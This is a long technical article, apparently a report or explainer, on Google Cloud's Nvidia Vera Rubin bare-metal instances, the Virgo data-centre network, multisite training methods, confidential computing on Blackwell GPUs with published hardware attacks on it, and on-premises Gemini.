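Bare metal also removes the hypervisor that would otherwise help keep customers apart. The provider has to separate them using equipment they can't control, such as network switches and dedicated network processors like the BlueField-4 in Nvidia's rack. The provider must also check a server's firmware before the next customer uses it, because the previous customer had closer access to it than a hypervisor would have allowed. If several customers share a rack, the provider has to divide up the NVLink switches too.

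Bare metal is also less convenient. A hypervisor lets a provider save the state of a running virtual machine or move it to another server before a repair. A bare-metal customer rents whole servers, maintains more of the software and has to save its own work so that it can restart after a fault. A company that trains large models would do most of this anyway, but the extra work makes A5X a poor choice for small or occasional jobs.

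Having a server to itself protects a customer from other customers, but the cloud company still physically controls the machine. Rubin and Vera also have circuits for keeping data secret from the cloud company. Harris told journalists in January that this protection covers the CPUs, the GPUs and the NVLink connections between them, and called it the first to work across a whole rack.

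## How the Virgo Network joins 80,000 or 960,000 GPUs

Virgo Network is the system of switches and cables that Google uses to join racks of AI chips into clusters, both for its own TPUs and for A5X. It can connect up to 80,000 GPUs at one site and up to 960,000 across several.

*Introducing Virgo Network, Google's scale-out AI data center fabric* (Siman-Tov and Singh, 2026) explains that Virgo carries only the traffic between AI chips in different racks or pods. A separate scale-up network, such as NVLink, joins the chips within a rack. Jupiter, Google's general data-centre network, connects the racks to storage and ordinary computers. Because the networks are separate, loading training data doesn't slow the exchanges between chips, and Google can upgrade one network without changing the others.

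Training strains a network because the chips calculate for a while and then all send their results at once. These bursts last milliseconds or less and can overfill the queues inside switches. A single late message can delay the whole job.

### Fewer layers of switches

Vahdat and Lohmeyer call Virgo a "collapsed fabric". A fabric is a network of switches with many parallel paths between any two machines, and "collapsed" here means that it has only two layers.

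In a two-layer fabric, each switch in the lower layer uses half of its ports for machines and the other half for links to the upper layer. Data from one rack to another passes through up to three switches, first a lower one, then an upper one, then another lower one. When a network outgrows two layers, engineers usually add a third, and data between distant racks then passes through five switches. Each extra switch adds delay and another queue.

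The number of ports on each switch limits how many machines two layers can join. With *k* ports per switch, two layers can join *k*²/2 machines at full speed, and three layers can join *k*³/4. Google hasn't said how many ports its switches have. As an example, Nvidia's Spectrum-6 switch can move 102.4 terabits a second, which an operator can divide into a few fast ports or many slow ones.

| Ports per switch | Speed of each port | Most GPUs with two layers | Most GPUs with three layers |
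|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1,600 gigabits a second | 2,048 | 65,536 |
| 512 | 200 gigabits a second | 131,072 | about 33.5 million |

A Rubin GPU has 1,600 gigabits a second of bandwidth to other racks. Even a three-layer network couldn't reach 80,000 GPUs with the fast ports. Each GPU needs eight connections with the slow ports, and the operator builds eight separate two-layer networks, called planes, and connects every GPU once to each plane. Virgo also has this multi-plane design, though Google hasn't published the number of planes.

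Fewer layers also mean fewer switches. By the same arithmetic, 80,000 GPUs need about 3,750 Spectrum-6 switches in two layers and about 6,250 in three. This ratio of 1.67 is probably the source of Nvidia's claim that multi-plane networks need 1.7 times fewer switches.

Planes also make the network more reliable. Each plane has its own control software, so in the eight-plane example, a fault in one plane would reduce a GPU's bandwidth by an eighth instead of disconnecting it.

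### The fourfold bandwidth claim

Vahdat and Lohmeyer write that Virgo has "4x the bandwidth of previous generations", without saying which ones. Siman-Tov and Singh specify that TPU 8t, Google's new training chip, has up to four times the bandwidth per chip of the previous TPU generation. Their claim of 40% lower delay is also for TPUs, on a network with no other traffic.

Neither figure applies to A5X. Google Cloud's documentation lists a maximum of 7,200 gigabits a second for an A5X instance, twice the 3,600 it lists for A4X Max, Google's previous Nvidia machine. The increase is at least partly due to Nvidia's new network cards, which can send twice as much data per GPU as the old ones.

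The TPU version of Virgo can join 134,000 chips at one site, two thirds more than the GPU version. Siman-Tov and Singh say it can carry 47 petabits (47,000 terabits) a second between one half of the chips and the other. That is about 350 gigabits a second per TPU if the total includes both directions, or 700 if it includes only one. A Rubin GPU has more than twice as much bandwidth by either count, so 80,000 GPUs at full speed would need a larger network than 134,000 TPUs. This may be why Google set a lower limit for GPUs.

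TPUs need less because more of their traffic stays on the scale-up network. Google groups TPU 8t chips in "superpods" of 9,600, so Virgo has to join only about 14 superpods to reach 134,000 chips, compared with about 1,111 racks to reach 80,000 GPUs.

### ConnectX-9 and the ideas from Falcon

When one Rubin GPU sends data to another over Virgo, the sending ConnectX-9 card reads the data directly from the first GPU's memory and splits it into packets. The receiving card writes the data directly into the second GPU's memory. This method, called remote direct memory access (RDMA), saves time because the CPUs don't have to copy the data.

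According to Google Cloud's *Create an AI-optimized instance with A4X Max*, the older A4X Max uses RoCE, a common form of RDMA. RoCE comes from InfiniBand, a type of network that loses almost no packets. Ordinary Ethernet switches drop packets when their queues are full. RoCE originally responded to a lost packet by resending it and everything sent after it. Newer network cards can resend individual packets, but only for some types of transfer.

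Google designed Falcon for networks that do lose packets, and opened it to other companies in October 2023, as Lenoski and Dukkipati (2023) announced in *Google opens Falcon, a reliable low-latency hardware transport, to the ecosystem*. Singhvi, Dukkipati and colleagues (2025), in *Falcon*, describe how it works:

1. The sending card splits each connection into several flows and gives each flow a different label. Switches use the label to choose a route, so the flows can take different paths.
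2. The card notes the time when it sends a packet (*t*₁) and when the acknowledgement comes back (*t*₄). The receiving card notes when the packet arrived (*t*₂) and when it sent the acknowledgement (*t*₃). The delay in the network is (*t*₄ − *t*₁) − (*t*₃ − *t*₂). The two clocks don't have to agree, because each subtraction uses only one of them.
3. A longer delay means that a queue is growing somewhere on the path. The card sends less data on that flow and more on the others.
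4. The receiving card stores packets that arrive out of order and reports which ones it has. The sending card waits long enough to distinguish a late packet from a lost one, then resends only the lost ones.

Singhvi and colleagues compared a 200-gigabit Falcon card with Nvidia's ConnectX-7 running RoCE. When a switch dropped up to 1% of packets at random, Falcon stayed close to full speed, while RoCE's useful throughput fell by a factor of up to 3.4. Falcon also beat RoCE's newer recovery method by 5 to 65%. When thousands of connections sent data to one server at once, RoCE lost 13% of the bandwidth and Falcon lost almost none.

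These results may overstate the benefit for A5X because ConnectX-7 is two generations older than ConnectX-9, and operators normally run RoCE on networks set up to avoid losing packets. In a simulation of AI training on 64 machines in two racks, using several paths cut communication time by up to 30% but total running time by at most 5%. Running time could fall by more in a cluster where the chips spend more of their time communicating.

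Vahdat and Lohmeyer also didn't say which of Falcon's ideas A5X would use, so ConnectX-9 in an A5X may not behave like the card in the paper.

### The same racks on Nvidia's switches

CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in GPUs, connects its Vera Rubin racks entirely with Nvidia equipment, using the same ConnectX-9 cards as Google but with Spectrum-6 switches. It gives each GPU 1,600 gigabits a second and says its multi-plane design can support more than 120,000 GPUs. That is consistent with the eight-plane limit of 131,072 in the table above, although CoreWeave doesn't say how many planes it uses.

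CoreWeave also offers InfiniBand, which is still its default for most customers, but it recommends the Ethernet version for larger clusters. CoreWeave's *Liquid-Cooled Switching Doubles AI Network Bandwidth Per Rack* reports that 16 of the new switches can fit in a rack. At that density, the switches for an 80,000-GPU network would fill about 230 racks.

Google's two-layer, multi-plane design is therefore not unique, and its single-site limit for Rubin GPUs is lower than CoreWeave's. The main difference is that Google controls its network design, so it can use the same one for TPUs and GPUs and change it without waiting for Nvidia, while CoreWeave gets switches and cards that Nvidia designed to work together. Nvidia names CoreWeave, Microsoft, Nebius, Oracle, SpaceXAI and Tesla as early users of Spectrum-6, but not Google.

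Nvidia claims that its Ethernet system performs up to 1.6 times better than off-the-shelf Ethernet and maintains up to 95% efficiency in installations of more than 100,000 GPUs. Virgo isn't off-the-shelf Ethernet, so this comparison doesn't show whether Nvidia's system or Virgo is faster.

### How much power the clusters would need

A full multisite cluster, with about 13,333 racks, is twelve times the size of a full single-site cluster, so it would need at least twelve sites. The multisite limit for TPUs, "more than one million", implies at least eight sites of 134,000 TPUs each.

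Manufacturers give different power figures for the Vera Rubin rack, partly because they count different things. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* and GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* describe complete systems customers can order, while Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre can hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs.

| Source and basis | Power per rack | 80,000 GPUs | 960,000 GPUs |
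|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, share of a whole data centre | 180 kW | 200 MW | 2.4 GW |
| Supermicro, cooling capacity for one rack | 227 kW | 252 MW | 3.0 GW |
| GIGABYTE, maximum for one rack | 240 kW | 267 MW | 3.2 GW |
| Supermicro, share of a 5 MW unit with 16 racks | 313 kW | 347 MW | 4.2 GW |

Nvidia's figure is the lowest even though it covers the whole data centre. It depends on MaxLPS, Nvidia's system for designing and running a site within a fixed power limit. Racks rarely all need maximum power at once, so the software can move spare power to the racks that need it. Nvidia says this makes room for up to 40% more GPUs. Without that gain, 100 megawatts would support about 29,000 GPUs, at about 250 kW per rack.

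Much of a data centre's power does not go to useful AI work. In Nvidia's example of a 100-megawatt site, cooling and other facility equipment use 20 megawatts and the racks lose 10. Another 10 are wasted when jobs fail, restart or save their progress, which leaves 60 for AI.

The single-site cluster is modest by late-2026 standards. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest site, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware. At 227 kW per rack, that could power about 330,000 Rubin GPUs, four times Google's single-site limit.

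A full multisite cluster would be far larger than any cluster at a single site. Its racks would need about three times as much power as New Carlisle has, and more than the 2,263 megawatts Epoch AI expects at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin in 2028. That is about a fifth of the 15.7 gigawatts Epoch AI counts across 99 AI data centres.

These comparisons are approximate. Epoch AI says its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. One of its pages lists Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, at 946 megawatts, and another lists it at 1,246, which would make it the largest. Three gigawatts would still be well above either figure.

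### Why sites are harder to join than racks

Google spreads AI work across sites because one location often can't supply enough power or space. Koley and Singh (2026) point out in *How we evolved Google's global and data center networks* that sending data over fibre is much easier than moving electricity. Google can therefore build where power is available and connect the sites afterwards.

The distance between those sites matters a great deal, but neither Google nor Nvidia gave it in April. Google's phrase "campus as a computer" suggests that some could be neighbouring buildings. Siman-Tov and Singh write that Jupiter connects sites for very large training runs, while Koley and Singh write that Virgo itself can span several data centres. Both accounts could be right if Virgo links nearby buildings and Jupiter links more distant ones.

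Singhvi and colleagues give 50 microseconds as a typical round trip within a cluster. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre in fibre, so a round trip between sites 1,000 km apart takes at least 10 milliseconds, 200 times as long.

A longer trip also means more data in transit, which the network cards must have room to store in case packets arrive out of order. Singhvi and colleagues argue that Falcon cards have enough memory because each connection needs at least five to ten times less bandwidth between clusters than within one. A tenfold reduction offsets a trip ten times as long, which is about 50 km of fibre. Beyond that distance, the connections have to slow down further or the cards need more memory.

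Bandwidth is usually the bigger problem. In ordinary training, each group of GPUs trains an identical copy of the model on different text. After each step, the groups have to combine their gradients, the numbers that determine how each parameter should change. A model with a trillion parameters has 2 TB of gradients if each takes two bytes.

The GPUs at each site can first add up their own gradients, so each site has only one 2 TB set to share. With two sites, each sends the other 2 TB. With twelve sites in a ring, each site sends about 3.7 TB under a common method, because the sites add up pieces of the gradients while passing them around the ring and then pass the finished sums around again.

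| Bandwidth from each site | Time with two sites | Time with twelve sites |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits a second | 40 seconds | 73 seconds |
| 3.2 terabits a second | 5 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 100 terabits a second | 0.16 seconds | 0.29 seconds |
| 1 petabit a second | 0.016 seconds | 0.029 seconds |

The speeds of 400 gigabits and 3.2 terabits come from a Google service that links customers' own data centres to its cloud, and Koley and Singh say it can grow to petabits. Google hasn't published the bandwidth between its A5X sites.

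These times are long compared with the calculation time. Suppose 960,000 GPUs train the trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens per step. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or 6 × 10²⁰ operations per step. If the GPUs each reach 40% of their rated four petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic, they finish in about 0.4 seconds. With 3.2 terabits a second from each site, they would wait about nine seconds for the gradients.

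At 100 terabits a second, the exchange takes less time than the calculation, and software can do much of it in the background. Training across all twelve sites in step is therefore possible in principle, but it needs enormous network capacity. The ring also needs 22 rounds of messages, so if neighbouring sites are 1,000 km apart, travel time through the fibre alone adds 0.11 seconds to each step.

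A mixture-of-experts model worsens the ratio of computation to communication. It needs less computation per token, but a large batch uses nearly all the experts, so the sites still have to exchange almost all the gradients.

Failures also become more common as a job uses more GPUs. If each GPU stops a job once every five years on average, a job on 80,000 GPUs stops about every 33 minutes, and one on 960,000 stops every 2.7 minutes. Google's software checks for slow or frozen machines and isolates them so that the job can restart from its last saved state. But if restarting took more than three minutes, the larger job would hardly make progress.

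### Training that synchronises less often

Some training methods let sites exchange data much less often. The best known is DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Each site independently trains its own full copy of the model for many steps, often hundreds. The sites then average their parameter changes, use the average to update a shared model, and resume training from that model.

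In the example above, 100 steps take about 40 seconds. If the sites exchange 3.7 TB only once in that time, the nine-second transfer at 3.2 terabits a second can run in the background. But the copies may drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse.

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard et al., 2025) describes a method that reduces the load further. Sites exchange one part of the model at a time, keep training during the exchange, and compress the changes they send. The method trained models with billions of parameters to similar quality with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Charles et al. (2025) found in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* that DiLoCo, when well tuned, improved relative to ordinary training as models grew.

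Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo* (2026) also deals with failures by letting the other sites continue when one stops or falls behind. The team trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, with only 2 to 5 gigabits a second between them. At two bytes per parameter, sending one full copy of the model over such a link takes 38 to 96 seconds, so ordinary training would have been impractical.

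This is good evidence that distant sites can train one model together. But a trillion-parameter model is about 80 times larger, and its quality could depend on the number of sites and the time between exchanges. Customers would also need to adapt their training software, because these methods change how the model learns as well as how the data travels.

Other work is easier to divide among sites. Each site can run its own copy of a finished model and answer different users without exchanging gradients. In reinforcement learning, some sites can generate answers while another trains on them. The generating sites mainly send text to the training site, which occasionally sends back new parameters. A customer could use 960,000 GPUs this way without running them as one tightly linked machine.

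### What Google promises at the upper limit

Google makes a stronger claim for its TPUs than for A5X. Koley and Singh write that up to a million TPU 8t chips can work as "a single logical cluster", with speed rising almost in proportion to the number of chips. They attribute this to Virgo combined with JAX and Pathways, Google's software for writing AI programs and spreading them over many chips. For A5X, Vahdat and Lohmeyer write only that Virgo supports up to 960,000 GPUs across multiple sites.

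That is a design limit and doesn't show that one training job would run well on all of those GPUs. Google had Vera Rubin racks running by July, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*, but running racks doesn't test a multisite cluster. A customer planning to train one model across several sites would need to know the distance and bandwidth between them, which Google didn't announce.

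## Confidential virtual machines with Blackwell GPUs

A company that rents a GPU normally has to trust the cloud provider with whatever the GPU processes. Encryption protects data stored on disks or crossing a network, but ordinary software has to decrypt the data in memory before computing with it. When a language model runs, this exposes the user's prompt, the answer, the key-value cache and the model's weights, as Asad and Grunseid (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. Anyone who controls the hypervisor or the server's operating system can read all of it.

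Confidential computing closes most of this gap in hardware. The CPU encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, and the GPU blocks outside access to the data it is processing. Through a process called attestation, the hardware can also produce a signed report of what is running, so the customer can check that the protection is on without relying on the provider's word.

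### Steps in a confidential session

Suppose a hospital wants to run its own language model on patient records in Google's cloud. A session goes roughly like this:

1. The hospital starts a confidential VM. The CPU creates a memory key for it, and the machine records a measurement, a short digital fingerprint of the software that the VM starts with. Changing a single byte of that software would change the fingerprint.
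2. The hospital turns on confidential mode on the GPU. According to Google Cloud's *Create a Confidential VM instance with GPU*, this is a separate step after creating the VM. The GPU and its driver inside the VM agree on secret keys. The driver then encrypts everything it sends and leaves it in a shared part of memory, where the GPU fetches it.
3. The hospital requests attestation of both chips and includes a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. The signatures on the reports trace back to the chip makers. Microsoft explained for the older A100 that Nvidia gives each GPU a unique identity in the factory for this purpose.
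4. A verifier, which can be the hospital's own software or an outside service, checks the signatures, fingerprints and firmware versions. If they are correct, a key server sends the VM the key to the model's weights, which the hospital had stored in encrypted form.
5. The VM decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPU through the protected channel. A doctor's application then checks the attestation, opens an encrypted connection that ends inside the VM, and sends a prompt. The answer comes back the same way.

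Web services often decrypt incoming messages at the edge of the provider's network and then pass them on, which would expose the prompt before it reached the protected machine. In June 2026, Google released open-source software that keeps prompts and answers encrypted all the way, as Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI*.

### Whom the customer still has to trust

This arrangement keeps out the hypervisor, Google's administrators and other customers on the same server. It doesn't stop Google from switching the machine off, and it doesn't hide when the customer uses the machine or how much data goes in and out.

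The customer still has to trust the chip makers, because a false report can look genuine if one of them loses a signing key or ships faulty firmware. The customer also has to trust the software inside the VM, because attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. A model server that wrote every prompt to an unprotected log would pass the check if its fingerprint matched the expected one.

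Customers must also trust the verifier. If Google runs it, they rely on Google to check its own machines. Lugani and Narjala announced that customers of Confidential Space, a Google service that lets organisations pool data without showing it to each other, can now use a verifier that Intel runs instead.

### The confidential version of G4

Confidential G4 is a version of Google's G4 virtual machine with one RTX PRO 6000 GPU and an AMD EPYC Turin processor. Google Cloud lists no larger size for confidential use, so the GPU's 96 GB of memory limits the size of the models it can run.

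Google's earlier confidential GPU machine, which has the older H100 and an Intel processor, became generally available in July 2025. Customers can get it only as a Spot machine or through "flex-start", a queue for spare capacity. Customers can also start a Confidential G4 on demand or reserve one in advance, and Lugani and Narjala say it is available in every region that has ordinary G4 machines. For a hospital that needs a service to run all day, this wider availability is probably a bigger improvement than the newer chip.

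Confidential G4 uses AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV). AMD's stronger version, SEV-SNP, also protects memory against tampering. With plain SEV, a malicious hypervisor can't read the memory but could replace part of it with an older encrypted copy. That weakens Buck's claim in Nvidia's April post that infrastructure operators could neither see nor alter protected data. Customers should check who signs the CPU's part of the attestation, because on earlier SEV machines Google supplied that part through a virtual security chip run by its own software.

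Buck's claim that this was the "first confidential computing offering of NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs in the cloud" is almost certainly wrong as worded. Corvex (2026), a smaller AI cloud company, had announced seven weeks earlier, on 3 March, that it had confidential computing in production on B200 servers, with encrypted links between the GPUs. Other providers had also had time to prepare, since Nvidia (2025) had listed confidential modes for single B200 and RTX PRO 6000 GPUs in its software release notes the previous August.

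Buck's claim may be true of the largest cloud companies, or of the RTX PRO 6000 alone. Microsoft was ahead of Google in the previous generation. Its Azure cloud was the first to offer confidential H100s, according to Su's Nvidia blog post *Now in General Availability*.

Google's release notes date the preview to 16 June, almost eight weeks after the two companies announced it. Perhaps only selected customers had access until then. If so, StorageReview's description of the machines as still "coming" in April was more accurate than it seemed.

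Nvidia announced general availability on 21 October, although Google had already recorded it on 7 August. ServerNews' *Google Cloud и NVIDIA запустят в ноябре инстансы на базе Vera Rubin* (2026), an account of Nvidia's post that day, names three customers: Vertebrae, Polaris Cloud and Confidential Core AI. Vertebrae's product processes workplace conversations, and the company uses the machines to keep them private. Its chief executive told Google that the company needed signed proof from the hardware that both the CPU and the GPU were in protected mode.

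Google's largest known confidential Blackwell project is for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple is expanding the service from its own data centres to Google Cloud, where Nvidia says its Blackwell GPUs will run models that Apple and Google built together. Lugani and Narjala list Intel's protection technology, TDX, as part of the system. G4 machines have AMD processors, so Apple must be using different ones, which Google hasn't named.

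### How much speed the protection costs

Lugani and Narjala promise "minimal performance impact" for Confidential G4 but give no figure. In July, Nvidia published benchmarks in which protected inference ran at up to 98% of normal speed. Independent results vary much more, from almost no loss of speed to a loss of more than a third.

Asad and Grunseid of Confidential.ai ran the most detailed tests on Blackwell. They used one server with eight B200 GPUs and Intel processors, and ran each job once with protection and once without, on the same disks and chips. Their employer presumably benefits from a low overhead figure, but they also published their worst results.

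Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's advertising technology company Anonym, tested Google Cloud's H100 machine in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for two models, as percentages of the lower, protected speed. As percentages of normal speed, which the table uses, the losses are 15% and 17%.

| Test | Model | GPUs | Setting | Throughput lost |
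|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B | 1 B200 | Unmodified software | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 B200 | Modified software, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion parameters) | 1 B200 | 16 to 64 requests at once | 2–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 8 B200s | Answers of 2,048 tokens | About 3% |
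| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 B200s | Answers of 2,048 tokens | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200s | Answers of 256 tokens | 14% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training a model with 41 billion parameters | 8 B200s | 16-bit arithmetic | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 10 requests a second | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 5 requests a second | 17% |

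The calculations themselves hardly slow down. Asad and Grunseid traced the loss to communication, first between the CPU and the GPU and then between GPUs.

The CPU directs the GPU with a stream of small commands. In confidential mode, each command goes through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. A nine-billion-parameter version of Qwen needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds per step. Its speed fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Programmers can avoid most of this delay by recording the commands once and submitting them as a single group.

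The other delay comes from copying each new token back to the CPU. Normally the GPU starts on the next token during the copy. Confidential mode makes the main program wait for the copy to finish, so the GPU sits idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread. This and a few smaller changes removed nearly all of the loss on one GPU.

Serving programs didn't yet include this change as standard when Asad and Grunseid ran their tests. A customer who installs ordinary software on a confidential machine could therefore lose a third of its speed and wrongly blame the hardware.

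Wang and colleagues didn't measure where their H100 lost time, so it's unclear how much better software would have helped. They also found that a machine reaches capacity at a lower load in confidential mode. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, the protected machine's throughput stopped rising at about 32 simultaneous requests, when it reached 0.84 requests a second. The unprotected machine's throughput kept rising until about 40 simultaneous requests, when it reached 1.01 requests a second. A company that sized its service from tests with few users could run out of capacity at busy times. The researchers suggest starting with 15 to 25% more capacity than an unprotected service would need.

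Other studies found smaller losses when the GPU had more work. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4 to 8% on H100s, which shrank as batches and inputs grew. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the same pattern on the later H200. This fits the mechanism Asad and Grunseid describe, because the fixed delay for each command matters less when each step takes longer.

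None of these studies tested the RTX PRO 6000. The single-GPU results are the closest guide to Confidential G4, which has only one GPU and so no links between GPUs to encrypt. Its AMD processor and slower GPU could still change the figures. A slower GPU might lose a smaller share of its performance, because the fixed delay would be a smaller part of each step.

### Protecting a whole rack

On 21 October Nvidia introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which protects models and data on dedicated servers without a hypervisor. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that Nvidia designed it for leading AI developers who run their models on other companies' hardware and want to manage their own software. Nvidia also extended confidential computing to racks with 72 Blackwell GPUs, and Google Cloud is adding support on A4X Max, its bare-metal machine with GB300 racks.

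The cloud company still physically controls a bare-metal server, so an AI developer's main worry is probably theft of the model's weights. These may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief could copy them in minutes.

ServerNews writes that Google "will become" one of the first cloud companies to offer protection for a whole rack on bare metal. Neither ServerNews nor Sina gives a start date or a release stage for A4X Max, so the October announcement was definite about G4 but only promised protection for racks. Sina lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale as other clouds that support Nvidia's confidential computing, but doesn't say which of them offer it for racks.

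Nvidia's confidential computing software for Blackwell supported one GPU in August 2025 and up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs in a server by July 2026. Protecting 72 GPUs together is harder for several reasons.

The first is the number of chips whose identity the system has to verify. Confidential G4 has one GPU and one CPU, while a GB300 rack has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. A large model's data passes through all of the rack's GPUs, so a single compromised GPU could leak part of it. A rack has 2,556 possible pairs of GPUs, and any pair may need to exchange data that the switches between them can't read. If a technician replaces a faulty tray, the system has to check the new chips before they join the group.

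Encryption also slows traffic between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured all-to-all exchanges, the pattern mixture-of-experts models use, on four B200s at 130 GB a second with encryption and 149 GB a second without. They call this a loss of about 10%, though it works out to 13%. They also found that confidential mode blocks multicast, which lets a switch copy one message to many GPUs at once, so the software must use a slower method.

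The delay for small messages was a bigger problem. A short write from one GPU to another took 14.5 microseconds with encryption and 3.7 without. In the hypothetical 60-layer model above, spread over 72 GPUs, the data travels to the experts and back in every layer, which makes 120 trips for each token. If each trip took 10.8 microseconds longer and the software couldn't overlap any of that delay with other work, encryption would add 1.3 milliseconds per token. Reading the memory and exchanging the data took about 7.5 milliseconds without encryption, so generation would take about a sixth longer.

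That estimate applies measurements from four B200s to a full rack of newer chips, whose encryption may be faster. In the MiniMax test, splitting the model across four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss from encryption, because fewer chips took part in each exchange, and still delivered 94% of the speed. Operators of confidential systems therefore have a reason to use no more GPUs per copy of a model than they need.

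Traffic between racks is harder still, because confidential mode on the B200 stops network cards, which are outside the protected area, from reading the GPU's memory directly. The data has to go through the CPU, which encrypts it. Asad and Grunseid measured at most about 10 GB a second per GPU on this path. A4X Max has 100 GB a second of network bandwidth per GPU, so about nine tenths would go unused at that speed. A4X Max may do better, because its GB300 racks have a much faster connection between CPU and GPU than the server they tested.

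A new standard, TDISP, could solve this by letting a network card prove its identity and join the protected area. It needs support from the CPU, the GPU and the card, and Asad and Grunseid's system didn't have that support. Verda, a smaller cloud company that already offers confidential B200 and B300 machines, tells customers that training across several servers in confidential mode is "a hard problem that the industry is still solving". For now, confidential computing is better suited to models that fit in one server or rack than to the giant clusters Google designed its network for.

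Vera Rubin racks, which Nvidia designed for rack-wide protection, should make this easier inside the rack. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises "near-native performance" but gives no measurements for the rack.

### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company van Schaik published TEE.fail, an attack on the CPUs that confidential computing depends on. They placed a small device between a server's processor and one of its memory modules and recorded the encrypted traffic. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that the equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

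The attack exploits a design trade-off in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same memory location always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer can see when a value repeats. The researchers used these patterns to work out secret keys. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system, which a dishonest operator would have but an outside hacker rarely would.

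On an Intel machine, the researchers extracted a key that let them sign false attestation reports. They could then present a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in another computer as if it came from their own machine, and run GPU programs without protection while the checks still passed. The attack worked because, once the CPU's report was false, nothing reliably tied the GPU's report to the machine that presented it. It did not break the GPU's own encryption.

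The researchers also extracted keys from a confidential VM on an AMD Zen 5 processor, the same generation as the Turin processors in Confidential G4. That VM used SEV-SNP, which is stronger than plain SEV, so there is no reason to expect plain SEV to resist the attack.

Both CPU makers replied that their products aren't meant to stop this kind of attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) wrote that the research didn't change its earlier statement. Chuang and colleagues add that Intel told them it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, so those processors will remain vulnerable.

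AMD also declined to fix a separate weakness that lets someone with access to the motherboard interfere with memory addresses. But it released firmware updates in December 2025 after researchers found a way to run their own code on the AMD chip that manages the protection, even though that attack also requires physical access. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD describes the updates as an extra layer of defence.

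The vendors' position is reasonable for a bank that rents machines from Google and mainly worries about hackers, other customers or a rogue administrator working remotely. Google's data centres have guards and locked cages, and an employee would have to get the equipment past them. The position is much weaker for services that let strangers add their own computers to a network and trust any machine that produces a valid report. Several of those services have started to check that a machine is in a known data centre, or to accept only processors on an approved list.

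Confidential computing offers less to customers who mainly fear Google itself, or a government that could compel Google to act. Google could still access their data secretly, but this would be much harder because it would have to tamper with a physical server instead of typing a command. These customers may prefer hardware on their own premises, where Nvidia says the same protection is available for Gemini.

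Some flaws can be exploited without physical access, and the vendors do accept responsibility for fixing those. Tom's Hardware reported on Fabricked, a weakness in SEV-SNP that allowed a malicious cloud company to read protected memory through firmware it controls. Google's release notes list vulnerabilities in AMD's Turin processors in October 2025, in Intel's TDX firmware in February 2026 and in SEV-SNP in April. Google wrote in the April entry that it had already addressed the problem, while the other two entries describe fixes still in progress.

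## Gemini on Blackwell GPUs in customers' own data centres

Google Distributed Cloud puts Google's software, and sometimes its hardware, in the customer's building, whereas even a confidential machine in Google's cloud leaves the customer's data in a building that Google controls. Since 2025 the software has included Gemini, whose weights Google doesn't publish.

Shirodkar (2025), in *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, gave four reasons why some organisations can't send their data to a public cloud: regulation, sovereignty, response time and the volume of data. A defence ministry may have networks with no link to the internet. A hospital may not be allowed to give patient records to another company, and a bank may have to show its regulator that it can keep working if a supplier fails. Shirodkar wrote that these customers could previously use only open models, and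 usually had to assemble the hardware and software themselves.

### Connected and air-gapped sites

A "connected" site has a permanent link to Google, which manages the software remotely, while an "air-gapped" site has no link to Google or the internet. Air-gapped systems range from full racks to rugged portable machines for field use, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud*.

On a connected site, the customer buys, installs and maintains the server for Gemini, while Google supplies and runs the software. Sambi describes the air-gapped hardware as purpose-built and supplied by Google. Customers can operate an air-gapped site themselves or have Google do it.

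According to *how it works*, Google Cloud's technical page for the connected version, each deployment is one Dell server with two Intel processors and eight H200 GPUs, which are from the Nvidia generation before Blackwell. The server weighs 113 kg and needs up to 11 kilowatts. The customer orders an exact list of parts, and a Google technician then visits to install the software.

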